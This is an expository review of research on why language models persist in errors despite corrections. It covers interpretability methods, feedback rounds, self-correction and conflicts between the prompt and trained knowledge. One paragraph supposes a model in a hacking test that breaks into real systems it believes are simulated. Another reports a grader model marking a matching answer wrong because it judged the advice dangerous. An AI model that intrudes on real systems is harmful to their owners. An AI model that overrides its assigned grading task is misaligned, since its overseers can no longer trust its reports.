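A model may have fewer usable steps than its number of layers suggests. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 and found no sign that the models used more layers for harder maths problems, or for questions that combine several facts, than for easy ones. The second half of the layers mostly adjusted the probabilities of the next token. Even a model with many layers may therefore fail to apply a correction when it answers immediately, if the correction's consequences take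 several steps to work out.

Reasoning can also help because a model that restates the correction puts it into the context a second time, closer to the answer. A tester can separate this effect from that of extra steps by supplying the intermediate result and still asking for an immediate answer, or by having the model restate the correction and then answer without further working. Changing a step in the written reasoning, as with the false price for the coat, shows whether the answer depends on that step.

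In the coin experiment, when three of the open models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67, whether the model had read them as a list or as totals. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the miscount, which is good evidence that the written number determined the answer.

A model may not reason even when it is allowed to. In physics and biology problems, Kawada and Kellis allowed up to 4,096 tokens of working, but ten of twelve models typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B was an exception. It adopted wrong suggestions 93% of the time when it had to answer at once, 45% when its working was short and 21% when it was long. The model determined the length of its working, so part of the difference between short and long working may come from differences between the problems. Some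 models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have a reasoning step that users can't switch off, so users can't compare their answers with and without reasoning.

### Two processes that no correction can reach

The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens before the model reads it, is one of two processes that are encapsulated in the strict sense. An instruction to look at each letter can't change how the tokenizer splits a word.

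A user can get around this by writing the word differently. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) does this by reformatting the strings in its letter-counting tests. The reformatting changes only the model's input. The tokenizer doesn't make every question about letters impossible, since a model may have learned a word's spelling in training.

The other strict case arises because each position in a left-to-right model attends only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at position 50 therefore depends only on tokens 1 to 50 at every layer, and a correction at position 200 can't change it.

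Suppose a prompt contains a long passage about a bank, followed by a note that "bank" means the side of a river. If the model has read "bank" as a place for money, the vectors for the passage keep that interpretation even after the note. The answer can draw on both the passage and the note, so it may still be right, but the model has to correct the misreading as it answers. If the note comes first, the vectors for the passage can reflect it.

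If this argument is right, corrections should work better when they come before the material they concern, but other effects can offset this. Kawada and Kellis found that later messages carry more weight than earlier ones, and in Ni's experiment with misleading notes, which position did more harm depended on the note's content. A better test is to put the correction after the passage and then repeat the passage, so that the model computes new vectors for it with the correction in context. If this works, and repeating the passage without the correction doesn't, the original vectors were probably the problem.

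### Look inside the model

Behavioural tests can narrow down the causes but can't show where in the network a correction fails. To find out, researchers need the model's weights, which the makers of most commercial models keep private. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small open models.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's activations, the numbers in its internal vectors. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) applies probes to models that miscount lists made of one repeated token. The probes could read the correct count from the first layer onward. In the middle and later layers, the probes were more accurate on these lists than on lists of different tokens, which the models counted correctly.

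A probe can show that information is decodable without showing that the model uses it. The probe may even be decoding something else that correlates with the right answer. In a list of one repeated token, for example, the count rises with the position of the last token, and models need to track position anyway, so a probe for the count may be decoding position.

The *logit lens* shows which words a model would favour if it stopped at a middle layer. It skips the remaining layers and sends the vector straight to the output stage. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, who compared middle layers with human reading times, give the formula:

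probabilities at layer *l* = softmax(norm(*h*) × *W*)

Here *h* is the vector at layer *l*, norm is the model's final rescaling step, *W* is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the counting study, the lens showed the wrong answer "8" becoming stable about 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-1.5B's layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that late layers also suppress the right answer in letter counting.

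The lens can miss an answer that is present, because middle layers needn't store information in the form that the output stage uses. It can also make ordinary processing look like suppression. If the second half of a network mostly adjusts probabilities, as Csordás and colleagues found, the leading answer may often change in the later layers without any suppression. To establish suppression, researchers need to show that the right answer was ahead and that particular components then lowered its ranking.

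Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied a related failure in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models examples with either right or wrong labels and read predictions from each layer. Early layers behaved much the same in both cases, but after a certain layer, accuracy fell steadily if the labels were wrong. Some late attention heads (units that carry out attention within a layer) were copying the false labels, and disabling those heads made accuracy fall less.

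*Activation patching* tests causes more directly. Suppose a model answers "Lille" after one wording of the museum correction and "Lyon" after another. Researchers can copy the vector at one layer and position from the successful run into the failed one and see whether the answer changes. If it does, something in that vector affected the answer.

Kawada and Kellis used patching to trace how a suggested number affects the answer in Llama-3.1-8B. In early layers, the vector at the suggested number influenced the answer more than the vector at the answer position did. This reversed about 79% of the way through the model, and at 81% in Qwen3-8B. Patching the answer position flipped only 19% of Llama's answers, so changing one position in one layer was usually not enough to flip the answer. Patching can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, and its results hold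 only for the prompts tested.

*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, it shifted the log-odds by a roughly constant amount, as if the model had started with a different prior. A small push might therefore be enough to make a correction that falls just short succeed, but it adds no evidence. Li and colleagues steered two models of 8 billion parameters once, at the end of a list of tosses. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the effect remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with over 40% of the effect of real tosses. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the steered estimate persisted about as well as one based on real tosses.

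Using steering and probes together can show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In one of Kawada and Kellis's problems, 4 × 28 + 15, the right answer is 127. Checking the last digit is enough to reject 138 but not 137. A probe could tell these two kinds of wrong answer apart in both Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, with scores of 0.84 and 0.75, where chance is about 0.5. Steering along the matching direction raised the share of suggestions Gemma accepted from 37% to 53% but barely changed Llama's answers. This suggests that only Gemma used the distinction, even though it was at least as clear in Llama.

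A failed attempt at steering is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the vector may have been poor. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect in the model phi-4-mini and couldn't say why. Even a successful attempt shows only that the direction can change the output. Researchers need to compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same size, as Kawada and Kellis did.

Asking the model why it ignored a correction is no substitute for these methods. Kawada and Kellis altered Llama's activations so that it adopted none of 60 suggested values, down from 28. The altered model still called 58 of the 60 values correct before it answered, but called all 60 incorrect afterward. Its explanation would presumably have changed too.

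### Modules and missing competence

An error that survives correction is only weak evidence of an encapsulated module of the kind Fodor described, because most of the causes in the table can produce such errors in a process with full access to the prompt. The evidence would be stronger if the correction had no effect on the process, whatever its wording, source or position, but patching the same information into the process changed the result. That would show that the process could use the information but doesn't receive it from the prompt.

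There is good evidence for a different kind of modularity. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) located the neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six models. The tasks covered language and formal, social and physical reasoning. Two tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different areas. Disabling one task's neurons cut accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same area and by 2.5% elsewhere.

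These neurons are specialised, but they aren't necessarily closed off from other information (encapsulated). They all draw on the same residual stream, and Han and colleagues didn't test whether information in a prompt could change what the neurons compute.

An error's persistence is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) rely on the distinction between what a system can do (competence) and what it does on a given occasion (performance). They compare models' trouble with letters to a perceptual limit, because the tokenizer hides the letters. They also point out that people make predictable mistakes without lacking the relevant ability. For example, many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the story is about Noah.

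A claim that a model has a hidden ability needs evidence that the model can succeed under some conditions. If the model that prices the coat at £100 gets £96 when it reasons first, it can do the arithmetic. If it still fails however the tester words the question, even with the rule, the intermediate price and plenty of room to reason, the simplest explanation is that this model can't do the calculation.

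## Corrections given after the model has answered

People usually correct a chatbot after it has made a mistake. By then the wrong answer is part of the conversation, so the model bases its next reply on both that answer and the correction. If the model fails again, the feedback may have been poor, or its earlier answer may have made it more likely to repeat the mistake.

### Ten rounds of feedback

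Jiang and colleagues tried to rule out poor feedback by giving the model that wrote it the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A *solver* model attempted each question. If it got the question wrong, the feedback model commented on the attempt and the solver tried again, for up to ten rounds. Each new prompt contained all the earlier attempts and comments. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking (written reasoning before the answer).

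The nine tasks were two sets of maths problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two of trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), three multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the science set GPQA), and two kinds of multiplication. Feedback came in three grades. In the lowest, the solver learned only that its answer was wrong. In the middle, the solver saw the right answer and then wrote comments on its own attempt. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback in the highest. In all three, the correct final answer was hidden from the solver when it tried again.

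Better feedback clearly helped. With the highest grade of feedback, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, compared with about 47% and 86% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. The explanations therefore removed about half of the AIME errors that remained after the simpler feedback, and about three-quarters of the GPQA errors. AIME has only 30 problems, though, so the difference there is about eight problems.

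Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After that, accuracy levelled off below the researchers' target for each task, which was the accuracy of an ideal solver that used all the feedback it received. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15 to 25 points short of the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA.

The multiple-choice results are the hardest to dismiss. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that eliminated each rejected option would reach the right one by its fourth attempt, even without understanding the question. Yet Maverick still got 14% of the questions wrong after ten rounds of being told its answer was incorrect. In the MMLU sets, solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options.

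The design makes feedback look more effective than it is, because a question left the experiment as soon as the solver got it right. Accuracy could therefore only rise, and there was no rerun without feedback to show how many of the successes were luck. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Łojek and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing external feedback, self-feedback and unguided revision as separate conditions across thirteen open models. The design may also make feedback look less effective in another respect, because the solvers reread all their failed attempts each time. In Verma's experiment with a small programming model, rereading a failed program led to near-copies of it, and something similar may have held these solvers back.

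### Is masked feedback a full correction?

Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the errors that the two versions of Claude 3.7 never fixed. It labeled between 62.8% and 100% of them as resistance, meaning that the feedback was sound but the solver didn't use it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

The top of that range is based on very few errors. For Claude with extended thinking on GPQA, 85.7% of the errors were attributed to resistance and 14.3% to poor feedback, which matches a split of six to one. On MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, where the percentages imply dozens of errors, resistance accounted for 63 to 72% and poor feedback for 25 to 31%. So the feedback was often poor even though the model giving it had the correct answer.

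The resistance category also probably includes some cases that weren't resistance. One published example asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, better known as the Green Revolution. Llama-4-Scout answered wheat and cited the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. It was then instructed to review the historical timeline and find the crop that was really the catalyst, and it answered wheat again. The feedback included no facts about any other crop, so Scout's only reason to change its answer was being told it was wrong. Borlaug's best-known work was on wheat, so the answer key may well be wrong.

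Masked feedback is a weak correction for trivia, because someone who doesn't know a fact can't derive it from a hint that their answer is wrong. It can be a strong correction for maths, because the feedback can explain every step except the last. But a solver may follow the explanation and still be unable to do the last step. The instructions to o4-mini included a category for problems too complicated for the solver, but the published breakdown doesn't list it separately.

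The two multiplication tasks show how much ability matters. In one, solvers multiplied five-digit decimal numbers, and both Claude models scored close to perfect even though the filter hid the partial products and the answer in the feedback. In the other, the numbers were in base 16, where 7 × 5 is written 23 because it is two sixteens and three. The filter left the partial products visible and hid only the final sum, yet no solver passed 20% after ten rounds. This suggests that these models from 2024 and 2025 couldn't reliably do long addition in base 16, though some may have reverted to decimal arithmetic, as models often do when a familiar problem has an unusual condition.

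The researchers also asked the solvers whether they understood the feedback and would update their beliefs. More than 95% of the replies to each question were yes, but the errors remained. This is a weak test of comprehension, because the solvers could easily say yes and didn't have to restate the feedback. Many of the surviving errors may be persistent in the sense used here, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

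### What predicts a stuck answer

Confidence seems to matter, but the result depends on how one measures it. Jiang and colleagues report that a measure called semantic entropy predicts resistance. To calculate it, they sampled 50 answers from the solver, grouped the ones that reached the same final answer, and applied the formula

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the probability of each group. If all 50 answers agree, *H* is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, it is about 0.69. For the solvers' most uniform answers, feedback fixed almost none of the initial errors. For the most scattered ones, it fixed 40 to 80%.

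A strong learned expectation favoring the old answer would likely produce this low entropy. But the researchers drew the 50 answers with the feedback already in the prompt, so low entropy is partly a measure of the resistance itself, not an explanation for it. Another measure, the average probability of the tokens in the first answer, predicted whether that answer was right but not whether feedback would improve it.

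Two other explanations had less support. For Llama-3.3 on PopQA, resistance to correction had no consistent relation with Wikipedia page views, which weakens the idea that errors are harder to correct when they concern subjects common in the training data, such as famous people and places. Harder problems did not produce more resistance either. Scout initially scored 2.2% on five-digit multiplication and 0.9% on six-digit multiplication, but feedback improved the six-digit score more.

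The stuck questions also differed from one model to another. Of the five-digit multiplications that at least one of the three Llama models failed, fewer than 1% were failed by all three. AIME had the most overlap, with five problems out of fourteen. This makes it unlikely that most of the stuck questions were impossible or had wrong answer keys, since every model should fail those.

Some of the failure came from the solver repeating answers it had been told were wrong. Making its token sampling more random each round barely helped. The researchers then had Scout and Maverick write 25 answers per round, discarded any that had already been rejected, and picked at random from the rest. This raised accuracy on the tasks they tried, which included multiple-choice and open questions. Accuracy still fell short of the targets, but picking at random ignores the rest of the feedback, so a better selection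 method might have raised it further.

### How much feedback adds to unaided revision

Feedback works better when an otherwise good answer has a specific fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted four kinds of fault in responses to 500 difficult requests. They reversed cause and effect, swapped one name for another, flipped a logical condition, or cut an essential detail. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes every user.

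Feedback raised the share of faults fixed by nearly four times as many percentage points for Qwen3-8B as for Gemini 3 Flash. But relative to no feedback, it cut the number of faults left unfixed by 68% for Gemini and 61% for Qwen, so the two models used it about equally well.

Gemini and Qwen differed more on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini resolved 89% of the issues when it saw the user's comment and 70% when it didn't, while Qwen resolved 53% and 26%. Feedback therefore reduced the number of unresolved issues by 63% for Gemini but only 36% for Qwen. The researchers had excluded comments that only expressed a preference, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, which left about half of the comments.

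The figures for real conversations are less reliable than the others. A judge model decided whether each revision had addressed the user's comment. Its agreement with human decisions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real conversations. A revision could also address a comment and still be incorrect.

These success rates are much higher than one might expect from the ten-round experiment, probably in part because some of the feedback spelled out the fix. Another reason is that the faults were planted. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original responses and Gemini added the faults, so the errors Gemini and Qwen were revising did not come from their own weaknesses.

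### The same mistake in someone else's words

Whether a model corrects a mistake can depend heavily on whose text contains it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested the same errors in the user's message and in the model's own reply. In one version, the user asked for 1 + 1 and then added that the answer was 3. In the other, the user only asked the question, and Tsui began the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and let the model continue. Neither version contained a correction.

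The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with planted errors, and 448 harder maths problems with errors that language models had really made. These are the average shares of right final answers for 14 open models that don't reason before answering:

| Where the mistake was | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
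| In the model's own reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| In the model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

Tsui calls the gap between the top two rows a blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake)

A blind spot of 0% means no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from the mistake in its own reply. The average blind spot was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%.

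The same model fixed the same mistake in the user's message, so it had the ability but lacked something to trigger the correction. "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so it is a weaker correction than even a general instruction to check one's work. It isn't quite neutral, however, because in ordinary writing a change of mind often follows it.

Two further experiments support this reading. In Llama-3.1-8B, Tsui computed the average difference between the activations for a mistake in the model's reply and for the same mistake in the user's message. Steering the activations towards those for the user's message raised accuracy on the school maths problems from 2% to 26%, still far below the 65% the model scored when the mistake was in the user's message. A random vector of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work through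 a different mechanism.

The other experiment concerned training. In five ordinary sets of post-training data, at least three-quarters of the examples contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. In two large sets of text written by reasoning models, a typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets, the model's accuracy on school maths after mistakes in its own answers rose from 2% to 36%, although almost none of the examples were about maths. Its accuracy after mistakes in the user's message fell from 65% to 56%, and this drop accounts for part of the reduction in the blind spot.

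Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B averaged 12%, which rose to 87% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning on, it averaged 84%. Some commercial models of the time had a blind spot, including Claude Sonnet 4 at 41%. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the problem has probably shrunk, though it may return when a developer turns reasoning off to save time or money.

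Pausing may not be enough for models to fix most of their real errors. When Tsui put errors that three small models had made and missed on their own in the user's message, the models corrected only 4 to 11% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how many right answers "Wait" would make wrong. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that asking models to review their work without outside feedback can make them switch back and forth between answers, even on simple factual questions.

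The blind spot is unlikely to explain most of the errors left after ten rounds of feedback, because those solvers had a clear signal to reconsider after every attempt, which is all that "Wait" provides. The remaining errors were more likely due to missing ability, missing information or a strong bias towards the old answer.

### Conclusions that later information should overturn

Sometimes later information makes a reasonable first answer wrong. If you know that birds usually fly and that Tweety is a bird, you may conclude that Tweety flies, but you should drop that conclusion if you learn that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this *defeasible reasoning*. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) presents a program that generates conversations of this kind, using invented words such as "Kitylu" in place of words like "bird" and "penguin" so that models can't rely on what they remember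 about real animals.

Each conversation starts with some general rules and a claim to assess, then adds facts one at a time. After each fact, the model answers whether the claim holds (yes, no or unknown). In the conversations about general rules with exceptions, it also classifies the new fact as strengthening the claim, weakening it or making no difference. The researchers ran nine models on 900 conversations. Among cases where the model had just answered yes, they compared those where the next fact supported the claim with those where it defeated the claim.

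On the rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 97% of the time after a supporting fact but only 3.5% of the time after a defeating one. GPT-5-mini answered correctly after only 20.3% of the defeating facts, although it labelled 95.4% of them as weakening the claim. For Llama-3.1-70B, the corresponding figures were 14.9% and 85.1%. Sadhu and colleagues say the models have the knowledge but don't use it in their answers.

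The labels may not show that the models fully understand the facts they fail to use, even though the models seem to pass a comprehension check on them, so this may not be a clear case of persistent error. In everyday English, evidence can weaken a claim without refuting it. A model could therefore label a fact as weakening and still answer yes, even though these facts defeat the claim under the rules of the test.

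The labels also depended on the order of the questions. The researchers normally asked about the claim first and the effect of the new fact second. When they reversed the order, Gemma-4-31B's share of correct labels for defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%. A model that understood the fact should have been able to label it correctly in either order.

The models could retract a conclusion in some settings. In simpler conversations, where properties pass down through a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks them, GPT-5-mini did equally well with supporting and defeating facts, and GPT-5.1's gap between the two shrank from 94 percentage points to 25. Gemma-4-12B had a gap of only 8 points even on the rules with exceptions.

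Written reasoning cut Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 points to 1. But reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap, because GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and its gap was 67 points. GPT-5-mini's mistakes rarely lasted, though, since it kept its first answer only 2% of the time when new facts should have changed it during the conversation, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1.

Some models had the opposite fault and changed their answers when they had no reason to. Llama-3.1-8B did so after 36% of the facts that were irrelevant to the claim, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%. Training a model to revise more readily could make this worse, and could also make the model more likely to accept false objections.

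A failure to revise a belief can have consequences outside a benchmark. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that its environment is simulated, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. If the model discounts signs that the systems it reaches are real, it may break into them. Here the prompt is the source of the false belief, and the model has to notice and interpret the evidence against it. An explicit message that the systems are real would be a correction in context, and a model that overlooked the evidence might still act on that message.

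## Facts in the prompt that contradict what the model learned in training

Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022 and lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained between the two matches will probably still call Argentina the world champions, but a sentence in the prompt about the later final can correct this. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses this example to introduce *knowledge conflict*, in which the prompt contradicts a model's parametric knowledge.

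Outdated facts are often easy to correct, because the model only has to find the answer in the prompt and repeat it. But most experiments on knowledge conflict use false sentences, such as "The capital of Poland is London". A false answer makes it obvious whether the model used the prompt or its training. It also means that a high rate of following the prompt doesn't show that the model is accurate.

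### The reversal curse

Some errors that a sentence in the prompt can fix are hard to fix by training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with each fact in 30 different wordings. The model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but 0% of the time when they put the name first. In the name-first case, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

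Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts stated in both orders did not fix the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Yet GPT-4 could easily infer the reverse when the original sentence was in its prompt, so the error is correctable. One might expect the opposite from human perception, where years of practice can sometimes change perceptions that a passing thought can't.

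Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in facts about real people. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. GPT-4 may have been trained not to reveal family details, which could explain the gap, but Llama models without such training had the same kind of gap. The paper's main example, Tom Cruise and his mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer, has since become well known, so a newer model that gets it right may have read the fact in both orders.

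*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a fact is a fair test only if the reversed statement follows from the original. For example, "Penguins are birds" gives a model no reason to say that birds are penguins.

The reversal curse probably arises because most language models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne makes the title more probable after the name but doesn't train the model to produce the name after the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to this training objective. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, are less affected.

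The order of the name and the title matters much less when the sentence is in the prompt. The vector for the title can include information about the name, which comes earlier in the sentence. When the user asks who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, attention can match the title in the question to the title in the sentence and copy the name. The model needs only a general ability to look things up in the prompt, so its weights don't have to contain anything about Hawthorne.

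The same ability lets a model use an updated fact. The model learned nothing in training about who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but it did learn an answer about the World Cup, and it may give that answer instead of the one in the prompt.

### Three kinds of conflict

How often the prompt wins depends a lot on how the conflict arises. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, distinguishes three situations, each with a different main influence on the outcome:

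| Regime | What the model sees | What mainly decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-source updating | A document and a question | How coherent and assertive the document is |
| Competitive integration | Its own earlier answer, then a document that contradicts it | How well the model knows the fact |
| Task-appropriate selection | An instruction to use either the document or its own knowledge | The instruction |

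Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each prompt contained one sentence with a false answer, and the table shows how often the models adopted it. "Obscure" questions are the third whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "well-known" questions are the third whose subjects had the most. The last column comes from a smaller test with 100 questions.

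| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, well-known | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

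The instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models did so essentially every time. Gemini almost always used the document's answer by default, but it could reject that answer when told to. DeepSeek appears to have kept its own answer more often than it did, because in about a quarter of its replies after giving that answer, it named neither option.

The commercial models showed competition only when their earlier answer appeared as their own turn in the conversation. GPT-5.5 adopted the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the user's message quoted its earlier answer, compared with 84.0% when the answer was in its own turn. This resembles Tsui's finding that models treat a mistake differently depending on whose text contains it. However, only the two-turn version included a remark that a new source disagreed, which could also have made the model less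 likely to adopt the false sentence.

Without any document, the models answered correctly only 40% to 62% of the time. When the user's message quoted Llama's earlier answer, Llama adopted the new answer 83% of the time if its earlier one had been wrong and 57% if it had been right. Most of the answers it kept were therefore correct. In the other four models, the difference was under 5 points and could have been due to chance.

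### Why studies disagree

Earlier studies differ widely on how often models keep their trained answer when the prompt contradicts it. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues found that models kept it about 47% of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, a 2023 paper by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, found that models followed the prompt about 96% of the time. The gap is at least 43 points, because models that kept 47% of their answers followed the prompt at most 53% of the time. Jeripity Venkata gives the gap as 49 points, but that figure subtracts the rate of keeping an answer from the rate of changing one.

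Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to differences in the documents. Longpre's team took existing passages and replaced the name that answered the question, leaving details that still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer throughout. This probably explains much of the gap, but the models were also two years apart, and Jeripity Venkata didn't compare the two kinds of passage directly.

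Fouilhé and colleagues compared a bare false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens in 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Replacing the sentence with the passage made the prompt's answer more probable in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

Coherent passages may work partly because they add length. In one Pythia model, adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate of following the prompt from 29% to 93%. But the same filler often lowered the rate in Qwen3 and Ministral-3, so extra length can't explain why coherent passages worked in all the models.

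Some of the other disagreements arise because researchers gave the models different tasks. A model that follows a single document may not do so when the prompt contains passages on both sides, because it tends to favour the one that matches what it learned in training. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" could change how often a model gave its memorised answer by 80 percentage points or more.

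Artificial tests may also exaggerate the problem. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models reject realistic documents less often than synthetic ones. But outdated facts may be harder to correct than most tests suggest. Augenstein's group found that facts that change over time or depend on one's viewpoint were harder to update from the prompt than facts that never change.

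This is odd, since one would expect the prompt to override such facts more easily. The model's uncertainty doesn't seem to be the reason, because the spread of its answers didn't predict its resistance to the prompt. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect for facts whose Wikidata entries people edit often. But those questions were mostly about directors and authors, so the edits rarely meant the answer had changed.

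### The same conflict in different tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflict the same and varied the task. They first identified what each model had learned, then gave it a passage that agreed with this, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, a model might have learned that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. In the plausible contradiction, the cause is the gravity of Mars, and in the absurd one it is a dance party.

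There were five tasks:

- copy the sentence that answers the question, which needs no knowledge;
- answer only from the passage;
- answer only from the model's own knowledge;
- combine the passage with the model's own knowledge;
- answer from two passages, one of which may contradict the model.

Passages that contradicted the models' knowledge made little difference to copying, though some models did slightly better with absurd ones. They lowered scores on tasks that drew on knowledge. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When it was supposed to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its knowledge. It therefore relied on the passage too much in the first task and too little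 in the second.

GPT-5.5 did much better in Jeripity Venkata's test, where it followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. It is a newer model, but the tests also differed. Jeripity Venkata used one unsupported sentence and warned that it might contain errors. Sun and colleagues used questions on which real sources disagree, so the plausible passages were often good evidence and could justify a different answer.

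Making a passage more convincing helps only when the model is supposed to answer from the passage. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the passage's answer was right, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 70% to 86% on the passage-only task but fell from 26% to 4% on the own-knowledge task.

The claim that conflict harms every knowledge task needs qualification. In the last two tasks, a contradiction requires the model to give two answers instead of one, which is harder in itself. The open models almost never gave both answers when combining a plausible passage with their own knowledge. In a separate test of how forcefully to word the instructions, Mistral-7B scored higher on the passage-only task when the passage contradicted what it had learned (58%) than when it didn't (45%).

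Knowledge conflict can also mislead a model that grades other models' answers. In one case, the passage said that toothache is treatable at home and recommended putting motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o was asked only to check whether an answer matched the key, "Yes", but it marked a matching answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

### Familiar words with new meanings

A capital city can't change because a prompt says so, but a word can have a new meaning if people agree to use it that way. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, asked nine models to translate Mandarin sentences after giving a familiar noun a new English meaning. For example, the word for "programmer" might now mean "apple". The study covered 150 nouns and introduced the new meanings in five ways:

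| How the prompt introduced the meaning | Translations using only the new meaning |
|---|---|
| Told to ignore any newly created rule | 59.7% |
| As a rule in a language game | 71.7% |
| As part of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5% |
| As a plain dictionary entry | 82.0% |
| Told to use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.5% |

The models used the new meaning in 86% of translations when the sentence suited it, as a sentence about ripeness suits "apple", and still in 64% when the sentence suited the old meaning. They were more likely to keep the old meaning of common words than of rare ones, which fits the idea that more exposure in training strengthens an association.

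Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered the overall rate from 75% to 57%. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) likewise found that models were less likely to follow factual claims worded tentatively. Stating the rule five times in a row didn't help, but its placement mattered. The rate was 75% with two copies of the rule between the instruction and the sentence, and 87% with one copy before the instruction and one after the sentence.

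In the translation study, larger models used the new meanings more often than smaller ones from the same family. Fouilhé and colleagues found the reverse for facts, with larger models tending to stick to what they had memorised. The results are compatible, because larger models have learned more facts that can conflict with the prompt. Even the small models in the translation study had learned most of the words, and the larger ones may have just been better at applying a definition.

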